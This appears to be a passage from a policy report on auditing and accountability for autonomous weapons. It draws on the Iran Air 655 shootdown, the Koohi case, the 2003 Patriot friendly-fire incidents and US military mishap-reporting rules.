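Falco and colleagues rely on insurers, courts and government agencies to make organisations accept audits. An insurer could refuse to cover a fleet of self-driving cars that had not been audited, and a court could treat the lack of an audit as evidence of negligence. These pressures hardly exist for weapons. Armed forces do not generally buy liability insurance for each munition, and foreign victims can rarely sue them. The government agency with the most power over a weapon is usually the defence ministry that wants it. In the United States, Congress is therefore the most realistic source of a requirement for independent audits.

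The proposal has a weakness even in civilian use, because the audited company may choose and pay the auditor. Falco and colleagues suggest licensing auditors, who could then lose their licences or face fines for false reports. A weapons auditor would be more independent if the legislature funded it, as Congress funds GAO, and if the defence ministry could neither choose nor dismiss its head.

### What an auditor of a weapon would need to see

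GAO's access to the Pentagon's classified list suggests that secrecy does not have to keep outside auditors away. But an auditor who wanted to judge a weapon, and not only the office responsible for it, would need much more than a list and a questionnaire:

- **A full inventory**, including secret weapons and every weapon with an autonomous mode, so that the auditor and not the programme decides which to examine
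- **The approval file**, with the requirements, risk assessment, legal review, limits on use and any waivers
- **Raw test data**, including failures, how the testers picked their cases, and which software version they used
- **The software in service**, or at least a way to run it on test cases that the developers have not seen
- **Records of use**, including uneventful missions and near misses
- **Operators and maintainers**, in interviews without their commanders present
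- **Reports of harm from outside the armed forces**, because the weapon's log may record a tank where there was really a bus

Suppliers may resist giving access to their software. Bot Mutiny reports that one Air Force response in the October audit included a complaint that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the military can't see these details, it can't show them to an auditor. It should demand access before signing the contract, while the supplier can still lose the sale. Running the software on hidden test cases is a useful fallback because it can reveal a fault without exposing the code, although it may not explain the cause.

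The auditor would also need secure computers and staff with clearances. The Marine Corps told GAO that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on a weapon would take place. The full findings would often have to stay secret, but the auditor could still publish a summary of how many weapons it examined, which rules their programmes broke and whether they had fixed the problems.

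Records of use would let an auditor check far more cases than testers could stage. Suppose a force has used a munition 5,000 times, and the auditor picks 300 of those uses at random. If the records show that all 300 stayed within the approved area and time limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all uses, or roughly 50, broke those limits. The calculation is the same as for test trials with no failures. It isn't valid if the programme chooses the 300 records, because the programme could leave out the bad ones.

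Missing records would cause a similar problem. If jamming had destroyed 30 of the 300 records and the other 270 were clean, up to 10% of the flights might still have broken the limits. Those flights might also be the most likely to have gone wrong, since jamming can cause failures as well as erase the evidence. The auditor should publish the number of missing records next to the number of breaches, so that a programme can't improve its results by losing the records of its worst flights.

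## Iran Air Flight 655 and who answers for a wrongful attack

An audit can show that an armed force broke its own rules, but someone else has to decide who should answer for the people a weapon killed. One of the best-documented attempts to decide this came after 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board.

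The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis tracked the aircraft, but the captain chose to attack it and turned the firing key, so the attack was not autonomous. Investigators knew from the start that a person had made the decision, and they had the ship's recordings. Even so, the Navy punished nobody, and no court ruled on whether the attack was lawful.

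### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking ships that carried each other's oil, and the US Navy was escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake. American captains then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July weekend.

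Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, when the Vincennes was already firing at Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns soon jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directed the fighting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what happened next, partly from the ship's data tapes.

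A crew member checked the airliner's transponder, which sends out an identifying code. He had set his device to pick up replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and left it on that area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The device registered a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 on the ship's large display.

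One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this. The ship radioed repeated warnings, some on a military frequency and one addressed to an "Iranian F-14". The airline pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not monitoring the civilian distress channel. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the crew member responsible for tactical information began reporting that it was descending. Rogers's chief air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the figures on his console. Rogers fired two missiles, which hit the airliner about seven minutes after the ship first detected it.

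| | What the crew reported | What the ship's tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code associated with F-14s | Only a code in the mode that airliners use |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | About 12,950 feet at launch and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots at launch |
| Path | Turning out of the airway to attack | Inside the airway throughout |

Without the tapes, the crew's account might have been accepted. Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially announced that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The tapes contradicted all three claims, and witnesses on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered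 the plane climbing.

However, engineers could not recover from the tapes what Rogers and two of his senior officers had done at their own consoles. If an autonomous weapon's recorder saved only sensor data, investigators would likewise have to guess what the people in charge saw and did.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that, because of stress, the crew member who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". He may also have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing.

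Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. The case is therefore a reason not to assume that a human decision makes an attack safer, but it does not show that a fully automatic system would have held its fire. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, and an operator had already labelled this one "unknown, assumed enemy". A machine programmed to attack any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not respond to warnings would also have fired.

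### The Navy inquiry

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered the inquiry on the day of the attack and gave it to Fogarty, a member of his own staff. Fogarty finished in less than four weeks. He found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that no negligent or culpable conduct by Navy personnel had caused the loss, and that nobody should face discipline.

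Fogarty also found that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". But the design itself made mistakes more likely, because the large display could not show altitude in real time and the crew had to read it from small consoles in the middle of a battle. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reassess the display and look for a way to make the transponder device follow a selected aircraft automatically.

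Crist was harder on the air-warfare adviser, giving him a non-punitive letter of censure for not ensuring that the information he passed to Rogers was accurate. Crist thought that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed, arguing that the aircraft could also have attacked from its true altitude and that Rogers had no time to resolve the uncertainty. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gun battle.

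The captain of the Sides tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat, which suggests that the data did not make the attack unavoidable. But he was not in a gun battle, and the plane was not heading straight for his ship.

Crowe also argued that such a letter is meant to be private and instructive, which so much publicity had made impossible. On 19 August Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn, and the president endorsed his actions the same day, according to the Reagan Library (1988). Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Some of the crew later received medals, and by 2018 the United States had not formally apologised, according to Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018).

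Fogarty's team had excellent access to the ship, its crew and its data, though not to the wreckage or the airliner's flight recorder. To its credit, the published report contradicted the Pentagon's first account. But everyone who judged the crew belonged to the chain of command that had sent the ship to the Gulf. They made useful technical recommendations, but only one person received a rebuke, a mild one that was later cancelled.

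Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which may have contributed to the problem. The move left a less experienced officer in the post that normally coordinates the ship's air defence. Crist thought this had in effect removed a second check on the reports reaching the captain, but that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen it.

### The families' lawsuit

Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and several companies for design defects in Aegis. They lost in the trial court and again on appeal. Judge Reinhardt wrote the appeal court's opinion in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

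The government argued that judges should not review military decisions. Reinhardt rejected this because American courts had long heard claims for damages against the armed forces, including claims about wartime operations. But a person can sue the US government only if Congress allows it, and Congress excluded claims "arising out of combatant activities" during "time of war". Reinhardt held that this exclusion covered undeclared wars, including the fighting in the Gulf.

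The exception applied whether or not the crew had been careful. Reinhardt wrote that it applied "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and that it would have covered even a deliberate attack on the airliner, as long as the attack's purpose was military. A suit over an autonomous weapon would probably face the same obstacle.

The companies could not claim the government's immunity. Reinhardt still held that federal law blocked the claims against them, because neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against in combat. He counted the passengers among those people, partly because their plane had taken off from a shared airport and its crew had not told the ship that it was civilian.

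One reason given in *Koohi* was that Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions. That argument is fair for Rogers, who had less than four minutes to decide, but much weaker for engineers who design a display or retrain target-recognition software in an office. *Koohi* protects them from lawsuits too, even though they have time to be careful and the prospect of a lawsuit might encourage them to be.

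### Iran's case at the International Court of Justice

Governments can bring complaints to international bodies that victims' relatives cannot use. Iran first complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. Dissatisfied with the response, it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, initially under two aviation treaties, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its main written argument, gives the filing date as 17 May 1989.

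The case brought out an important fact about the location of the Vincennes. Its crew had told the approaching aircraft that the ship was in international waters, but Reinhardt noted that the Justice Department's briefs to the international court placed the ship in Iranian waters.

The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the attack. Under the agreement filed at the International Court of Justice, the United States paid $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The rest settled other disputes between the countries and included old bank balances (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996). Both sides then dropped the case (International Court of Justice, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, 1996), so the judges never decided whether the United States had broken international law.

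This was the only one of the three routes that won money for the families, and it depended on their government's willingness to sue. The relatives of a stateless victim, or of a victim whose government is allied with the attacker, might have no government to sue for them.

### Four forms of accountability

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, defines accountability using six questions from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw: who must answer, to whom, for what, by what process, by what standard, and with what consequences? The answers differ for each form of accountability.

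State responsibility applies when a state's agents break one of its international obligations. The SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes it as collective responsibility. It can cover failures in a weapon's development as well as its use. A major advantage for autonomous weapons is that a claimant doesn't always have to prove which engineer or officer had a guilty mind. The claimant still has to show a breach, and lawyers disagree about when an unintended attack amounts to one. Enforcement is also weak, because the International Court of Justice has limited jurisdiction and only states can bring cases before it.

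Criminal responsibility falls on individuals. An operator commits a war crime by deliberately using a weapon to attack civilians, or by launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An honest mistake is different from either crime. The Vincennes crew believed that they were attacking a fighter, so they did not intend to kill civilians.

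Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. At the International Criminal Court it generally is not, while Dickinson, following the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, treats it as enough for most of them. Negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, is generally not enough.

A commander who orders an unlawful attack faces the same tests as the operator. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it cannot have criminal intent. Criminal law therefore works best against people who misuse an autonomous weapon and poorly against those who use it carelessly.

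**Civil liability** requires a wrongdoer to compensate the victim. It usually covers negligence, so in principle it suits weapons that fail by accident. Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if nobody had criminal intent. Dickinson doubts that this would add much to existing state responsibility, and points out that few courts could hear the claims. In domestic courts, immunity can protect the government and its contractors from any examination of their mistakes, as it did in *Koohi*.

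**Administrative accountability** consists of inquiries, penalties and reforms within the government. Dickinson argues that the debate about autonomous weapons has largely overlooked it. An internal inquiry can cover errors that are not crimes, and it can lead to changes in training or equipment as well as punishment.

Her main example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. The gunship's crew had taken off early, without the list of protected sites. Officers who had the list approved the attack without realising the coordinates matched the hospital's. The military's investigation found violations of the law of war, but no war crimes. Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties ranging from retraining to removal from command, and the defence secretary ordered reviews of training and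 the rules for using force.

The Flight 655 inquiry was also administrative, and it ended with no penalties. The contrast suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the people in charge, and Dickinson acknowledges that their independence is sometimes doubtful. Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, suggested that the Pentagon should have investigated Kunduz through a more formal court of inquiry, mostly open to the public. He also wanted someone outside the chain of command to decide whether to prosecute. Either change would have made the 1988 inquiry more credible.

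### The responsibility gap

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow published the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He holds that nobody can wage war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If a machine makes choices that its programmers cannot predict, and they have warned the buyer of this, it seems unfair to blame them. It also seems unfair to blame a commander who could not control those choices, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

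Human Rights Watch made a more legal version of this argument in 2015. It said that prosecutors would struggle to prove that operators or commanders had criminal intent, and that immunity and the difficulty of proving a defect would usually defeat civil suits. *Koohi* supports the point about immunity.

Flight 655 complicates the argument, because a similar gap arose without an autonomous weapon. The people who made the mistakes could be identified, but the law did not treat an honest mistake as a crime, immunity blocked the lawsuit, and the Navy chose not to discipline anyone. Banning autonomous weapons would not remove any of these obstacles.

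Autonomy could still widen the gap. Fogarty could trace the false F-14 label to one device and the false descent largely to one crew member. An error in learned software might come from thousands of training pictures that several teams had collected, perhaps without anyone doing anything obviously wrong. Even in 1988, many companies could be blamed. Tashima describes another suit over Flight 655, *Nejad v. United States*, which named 12 defence contractors.

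The legal scholar Jens Ohlin has replied that criminal law already deals with leaders who cause harm through an organisation they do not control in every detail. By analogy, a commander could be responsible for a machine that has some discretion. This seems right for a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it often attacks civilians. The analogy is weaker when the weapon fails in a way nobody expected. Dickinson doubts that the idea of effective control fits complex weapons well, and Ohlin accepts that the commander would have to be at least reckless.

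Bo and colleagues focus on assigning duties before anything goes wrong. States at the Geneva talks have agreed that autonomous weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command, but Bo and colleagues note that what such a chain looks like is still unclear. They want states to decide who must do what, when and where, and what knowledge and care each person needs. They also suggest identifying technical features that would make it hard to trace a violation back to a human. Software whose reasoning nobody can interpret would make tracing harder, although digital logs could help.

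Their approach is the most useful of these replies for designing oversight, because a person can fairly be held responsible for neglecting a clear duty even if they could not predict exactly what the machine would do. It does not fully answer Sparrow, because if everyone does their duty and the weapon still kills civilians, there may be nobody to blame.

### A bus and a software update

Suppose an American munition hunts rocket launchers by itself. Version 7 of its software has a good record. Engineers retrain it on winter pictures to produce version 8. Testers show both versions the same 200 pictures of buses. Version 7 gets them all right, but version 8 mistakes six for launchers.

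If the two versions were equally likely to be the one that erred on each of those six pictures, the chance of version 8 making all six errors would be (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. That should prompt more tests, but an official treats the update as minor and approves it without a new review. A commander sends the munition over a road, an operator launches it within the approved area, and it hits a bus and kills 14 people.

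Who should answer depends on where the test result went:

- **The testers kept it to themselves.** They failed in their duty to report, and an internal inquiry could discipline them. The official, the commander and the operator have a good defence, provided that they had no reason to ask for the result.
- **The official saw it and approved the update anyway.** An inquiry could fault the decision. A criminal case would be harder, because it is unclear when someone who approves a weapon, but does not use it, takes part in a war crime.
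- **The commander received a warning about buses and knew that the road was a bus route.** The commander may have been reckless, and could face prosecution, with the test report as evidence, in a court that accepts recklessness.
- **Version 8 passed every test.** Perhaps nobody neglected a duty. No individual deserves punishment, but the state can still investigate, withdraw the software and compensate the families.

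Sparrow's argument is strongest in the last case. In the other three, the records can show who neglected a duty, although the law may not provide a suitable penalty.

The table applies current American law and practice to the attack on the bus. "Empty" marks places where people outside the government have no usable remedy, or where no body is assigned to judge the person.

| Who | Duty | Record that would show a breach | Forum | Sanction |
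|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To the military: meet the contract. To people near the target: **Empty**, under *Koohi* | Training data, version history and company tests | For the military: a contract dispute. For victims: **Empty** | For the military: withheld payment or lost contracts. For victims: **Empty** |
| Tester | Test the new version and report its failures | Test plan, raw results and signed report | Internal inquiry | Reprimand or reassignment |
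| Approving official | Decide whether the update needs a new review, and set limits on use | Signed decision, with the evidence the official saw | **Empty**: Congress may ask questions, but no body has to judge the decision | **Empty**: superiors can dismiss the official, but no penalty is set |
| Commander | Choose a lawful area and time, and take precautions | Orders, intelligence on the road, and a signed list of known failures | Military inquiry, or court martial for a suspected crime | Reprimand or loss of command; prison after a conviction |
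| Operator | Stay within the orders, and stop the attack if possible | Mission log, radio traffic and a recording of the display | Military inquiry, or court martial for a suspected crime | Reprimand, or loss of rank or pay; prison after a conviction |
| State | Obey the law of war and suppress violations | All the records above, and the state's own investigation | For another state: the International Court of Justice, if it has jurisdiction. For victims: **Empty** | Compensation, by judgment or settlement |

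The people closest to the launch face the clearest penalties, although the decisive mistake in this example may have happened months earlier. A government could fill the approving official's cells fairly easily by requiring the official to give written reasons for skipping a new review, and telling an outside inspector to examine those reasons after any wrongful attack. Britain's armed forces already name certain officers, called duty holders, who are personally responsible for risks to life. The House committee's bill would have the Pentagon identify the commanders or operators responsible for each use of force, but not the official who approved version 8.

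Filling the developer's empty cells would probably take a new law. Congress could let victims sue over faults that a company knowingly concealed, while keeping the protection for decisions made in combat. Companies would object that secret evidence could prevent them from defending themselves, so a closed tribunal might suit these claims better than an ordinary court.

The United States could compensate the families of the people killed on the bus once it had established that its munition killed them, without first deciding whether anyone was at fault. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in *Koohi*, noted that the United States had paid the estates of Flight 655's passengers while making a point of admitting no wrongdoing. Such payments would help families even when nobody had neglected a duty, but they would not replace an investigation, because a government that could pay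 without saying anything more might leave version 8 in service.

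## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 and military fault reporting

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system, and each battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. A battery can fire with or without a person approving the target. Some of the faults behind the shootdowns had already appeared in exercises and tests, but the military had not fixed them.

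*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

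### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

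The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

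Other failures left the crew with little chance of noticing the error:

- **Identification:** The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Communications:** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.
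- **Training:** Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.
- **Airspace planning:** The return route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but only a crew who knew about the failure could use it.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

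The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but uses the word to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The summary does not give the firing mode. It describes the crew as launching the missile, while Hawley's account implies that the system was in automatic mode, so it is unclear whether someone chose to fire or failed to stop the system from firing.

### The F/A-18

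After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a last e-mail home, White had named American Patriots as a top concern, UPI (2003) reported. By Hawley's account, the sequence was:

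1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track that looked like a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, and found the F/A-18.

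The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A safeguard that commanders had added after the previous accident helped cause this one, because it gave an order to get ready the effect of an order to fire.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that one battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Neither account says exactly how long the crews had to decide.

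The difference matters for accountability because in Central Command's version people decided to attack the wrong target, while in Hawley's nobody meant to fire yet. If they survive, time-stamped records of the orders, the firing mode and the launchers' status could settle the question. The agreement between the sites was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled both radars, in which case the second report added little to the first.

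### How crews came to trust the system

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot's designers had adapted the firing logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army complacent. It kept using automatic mode while assigning less experienced crews and cutting their training, which became rote drills. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and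 had lost some of their skill at tracking all the aircraft around them.

Even very accurate software can mislead crews when real targets are rare. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in Iraq and counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were one million such observations and the software wrongly labelled one in 100,000 as a missile. It would produce ten false alarms, compared with nine genuine ones. Crews that fired at every alarm would be wrong more than half the time, even though the software had classified 99.999% of the observations of friendly aircraft correctly.

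The real record was better than that, but two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were still attacks on friendly aircraft.

### Warnings before the war

The task force found that the main encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in Iraq. This was "not exactly a surprise", because the system had also done very poorly in many training exercises. The task force remained "puzzled" that the problem had never gained enough support to be fixed properly. One likely difficulty is that IFF needs working equipment in both the aircraft and the battery, which often belong to different services.

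There had also been warnings about automatic mode. During the 1991 war, people reported close calls in which Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft, but the reports remained anecdotal. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious, but he did not succeed. Some of the same errors appeared in operational tests before 2003. A member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

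Hawley blames the lack of action partly on complacency and partly on how the Pentagon buys weapons. Most serious testing comes near the end of development, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. This helps explain how the Army could field the weapon with a fault that a test office had already found.

The task force recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less confident that people can do this job. Operators may watch an uneventful screen for days and then have to understand a problem and intervene within seconds. An Army general, Michael Vane, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that the weapon is in practice fully automated if the crew lack the skill to judge the system's decisions.

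Removing the automation would be dangerous too. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the task force counted eight successes and one probable success. A heavier attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. Hawley would therefore keep automatic mode for such attacks, but train crews on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust it. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. As of 2017, though, it had not substantially lengthened the training, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

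This matters for any autonomous weapon whose approval depends on a human supervisor. Patriot already had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody had clearly defined and that people could claim to meet by keeping someone at the controls. Operational testers would need to measure how often tired, ordinary crews press the stop button when the system is wrong and when it is right, as well as whether the button works.

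### Who answered for the shootdowns

Neither shootdown led to announced punishment. For the Tornado, Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). For the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In December 2004, 20 months after White's death, Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

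The decision not to discipline the crews is hard to fault. But the inquiries traced the causes well beyond the crews, and discipline seems to have been considered only for them. Neither the British summary nor the task force's identifies any official who should have fixed the IFF, narrowed the classification criteria or ensured that the battery had its communications equipment.

The British inquiry's board came from outside the US Army but had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and statements from American witnesses. Few victims of a wrongful attack get such access, and Iran had nothing like it after Flight 655. The inquiry criticised both countries' arrangements and published a summary. The board was not independent of everyone involved, because the RAF was also investigating its own aircraft and procedures.

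### What US forces have to report

The Pentagon's current accident rules are in *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last amended in 2019. A Department of Defense list from September 2026 shows them still in force. The rules count any unintended death, injury, illness or property damage as a "mishap" unless one of 21 exemptions applies.

The military then grades the mishap by the worst harm it caused:

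| Class | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | At least $2 million, or a destroyed aircraft |
| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital | At least $500,000 |
| C | At least one day away from work | At least $50,000 |
| D | A less serious recordable injury or illness | At least $20,000 |

The loss of a drone weighing less than 1,320 pounds is not automatically a Class A mishap, as the loss of a larger aircraft would be. This rule makes sense for counting losses, since small drones are cheap and crash often, but it is a poor guide to the danger of an autonomous weapon, because a $15,000 drone can carry software that attacks the wrong people.

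Standard records are meant to help the services notice trends. The Pentagon has also created a task force to look for shared risk factors behind "concerning trends in aviation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

Losses from direct enemy action, harm from deliberate crimes and expected damage during weapons tests are exempt. Suspected friendly fire always requires both a safety investigation and a legal one, and units must notify US Joint Forces Command within 48 hours. That command was also supposed to keep a database of causes. It closed in 2011, but the amended rules still name it.

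The definition of friendly fire covers US and allied troops, their officials and contractors, and aid workers accompanying US forces, but not local civilians. The general definition of a mishap does include unintended injuries to outsiders, but it is unclear how the second question applies to a mistaken attack. If a crew destroys a bus that it mistook for a troop carrier, it intended to destroy the vehicle but not to kill the people actually inside. Directive 3000.09 would treat this as an unintended engagement, a category that the accident rules do not contain.

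### Two investigations of one event

The Pentagon separates safety investigations, which exist only to prevent another mishap, from legal investigations, which gather evidence for discipline, lawsuits, compensation claims and public release. It does so because a witness who expects punishment has a reason to hide a mistake that other crews need to know about.

Safety investigators can promise confidentiality to a particular witness when they need it to get a frank account. They must make the promise explicitly and on record, and may not offer it routinely to every witness. The military cannot use the witness's statement to punish anyone or decide who owes damages. The same protection, called safety privilege, covers the investigators' analysis and conclusions.

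Suppose a Patriot operator tells a safety investigator that they ignored a warning because the system had given ten false ones that day. The safety team can use the admission to change the software or the training. A separate legal team, with different members, cannot use the admission but can question the operator itself. The legal team also has access to the wreckage and to factual records such as raw flight data, because privilege does not protect them. If the safety team discovers that a crime contributed to the mishap, it must suspend its work and alert the authorities.

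This arrangement seems fair for a crew's mistakes, and civil pilots can report theirs confidentially in a similar way. But it withholds a great deal from outsiders. The leaders of the two armed services committees in Congress can ask to read a privileged report, but they cannot keep a copy or publish its contents. Families normally have to rely on the legal report. If only the safety team works out why software selected the wrong target, the people harmed may never see the explanation. Clearly classifying logs of targets, firing modes and software versions as factual information would reduce this problem, because both teams could then use them.

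Privilege also does not make the safety investigation independent. The rules call for a disinterested investigator "whenever possible", but the combatant commander reviews a friendly-fire report before it goes to the service's safety centre and can propose changes to its findings on causes. For serious mishaps related to a weapon's design, the programme office supplies the hazard analysis. The commander and the programme office both have valuable knowledge, but they also have a stake in the conclusion.

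### Failures that leave no mishap

The rules do not require the services to report near misses in the same way. If an event is not a mishap, officials should "consider" treating it as a near miss under their own service's guidance.

In a study for the Pentagon, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation CNA consulted experts on six military reporting systems, including ones for bird strikes, parachute malfunctions and cranes. None of the six was specifically for autonomous weapons. GAO found that even services flying the same aircraft, the Osprey tiltrotor, had not proactively shared hazard and accident reports with one another's units.

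Applied to an autonomous munition, the accident rules would give results like these:

| What happens | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| It hits an allied truck | Friendly fire, with two investigations |
| It locks onto an ambulance and the operator cancels the attack | No mishap; possibly a near miss under the service's own rules |
| It attacks a burnt-out wreck, as its operator intended | No mishap, although the software wasted a weapon and may have the same fault elsewhere |
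| It fails to recognise an enemy launcher, which then kills soldiers | Probably exempt as enemy action |
| It picks the wrong target in a trial and causes only expected damage | Exempt as a mishap, though testers should record it |
| It destroys a bus that the crew took for a military vehicle | Unclear, and outside the definition of friendly fire |

The cancelled attack on the ambulance is the easiest of these to overlook, because the safeguard worked. Suppose operators cancel 95% of wrong target locks. There would be about 19 cancelled attacks for every wrongful one, and a system that counted only harm would miss them all. If a software update then doubled the number of wrong locks from 20 a month to 40, wrongful attacks would rise from an average of one a month to two. But even without the update, about a quarter of months would have two or more wrongful attacks by chance, whereas 40 wrong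 locks in a month would almost certainly indicate a problem.

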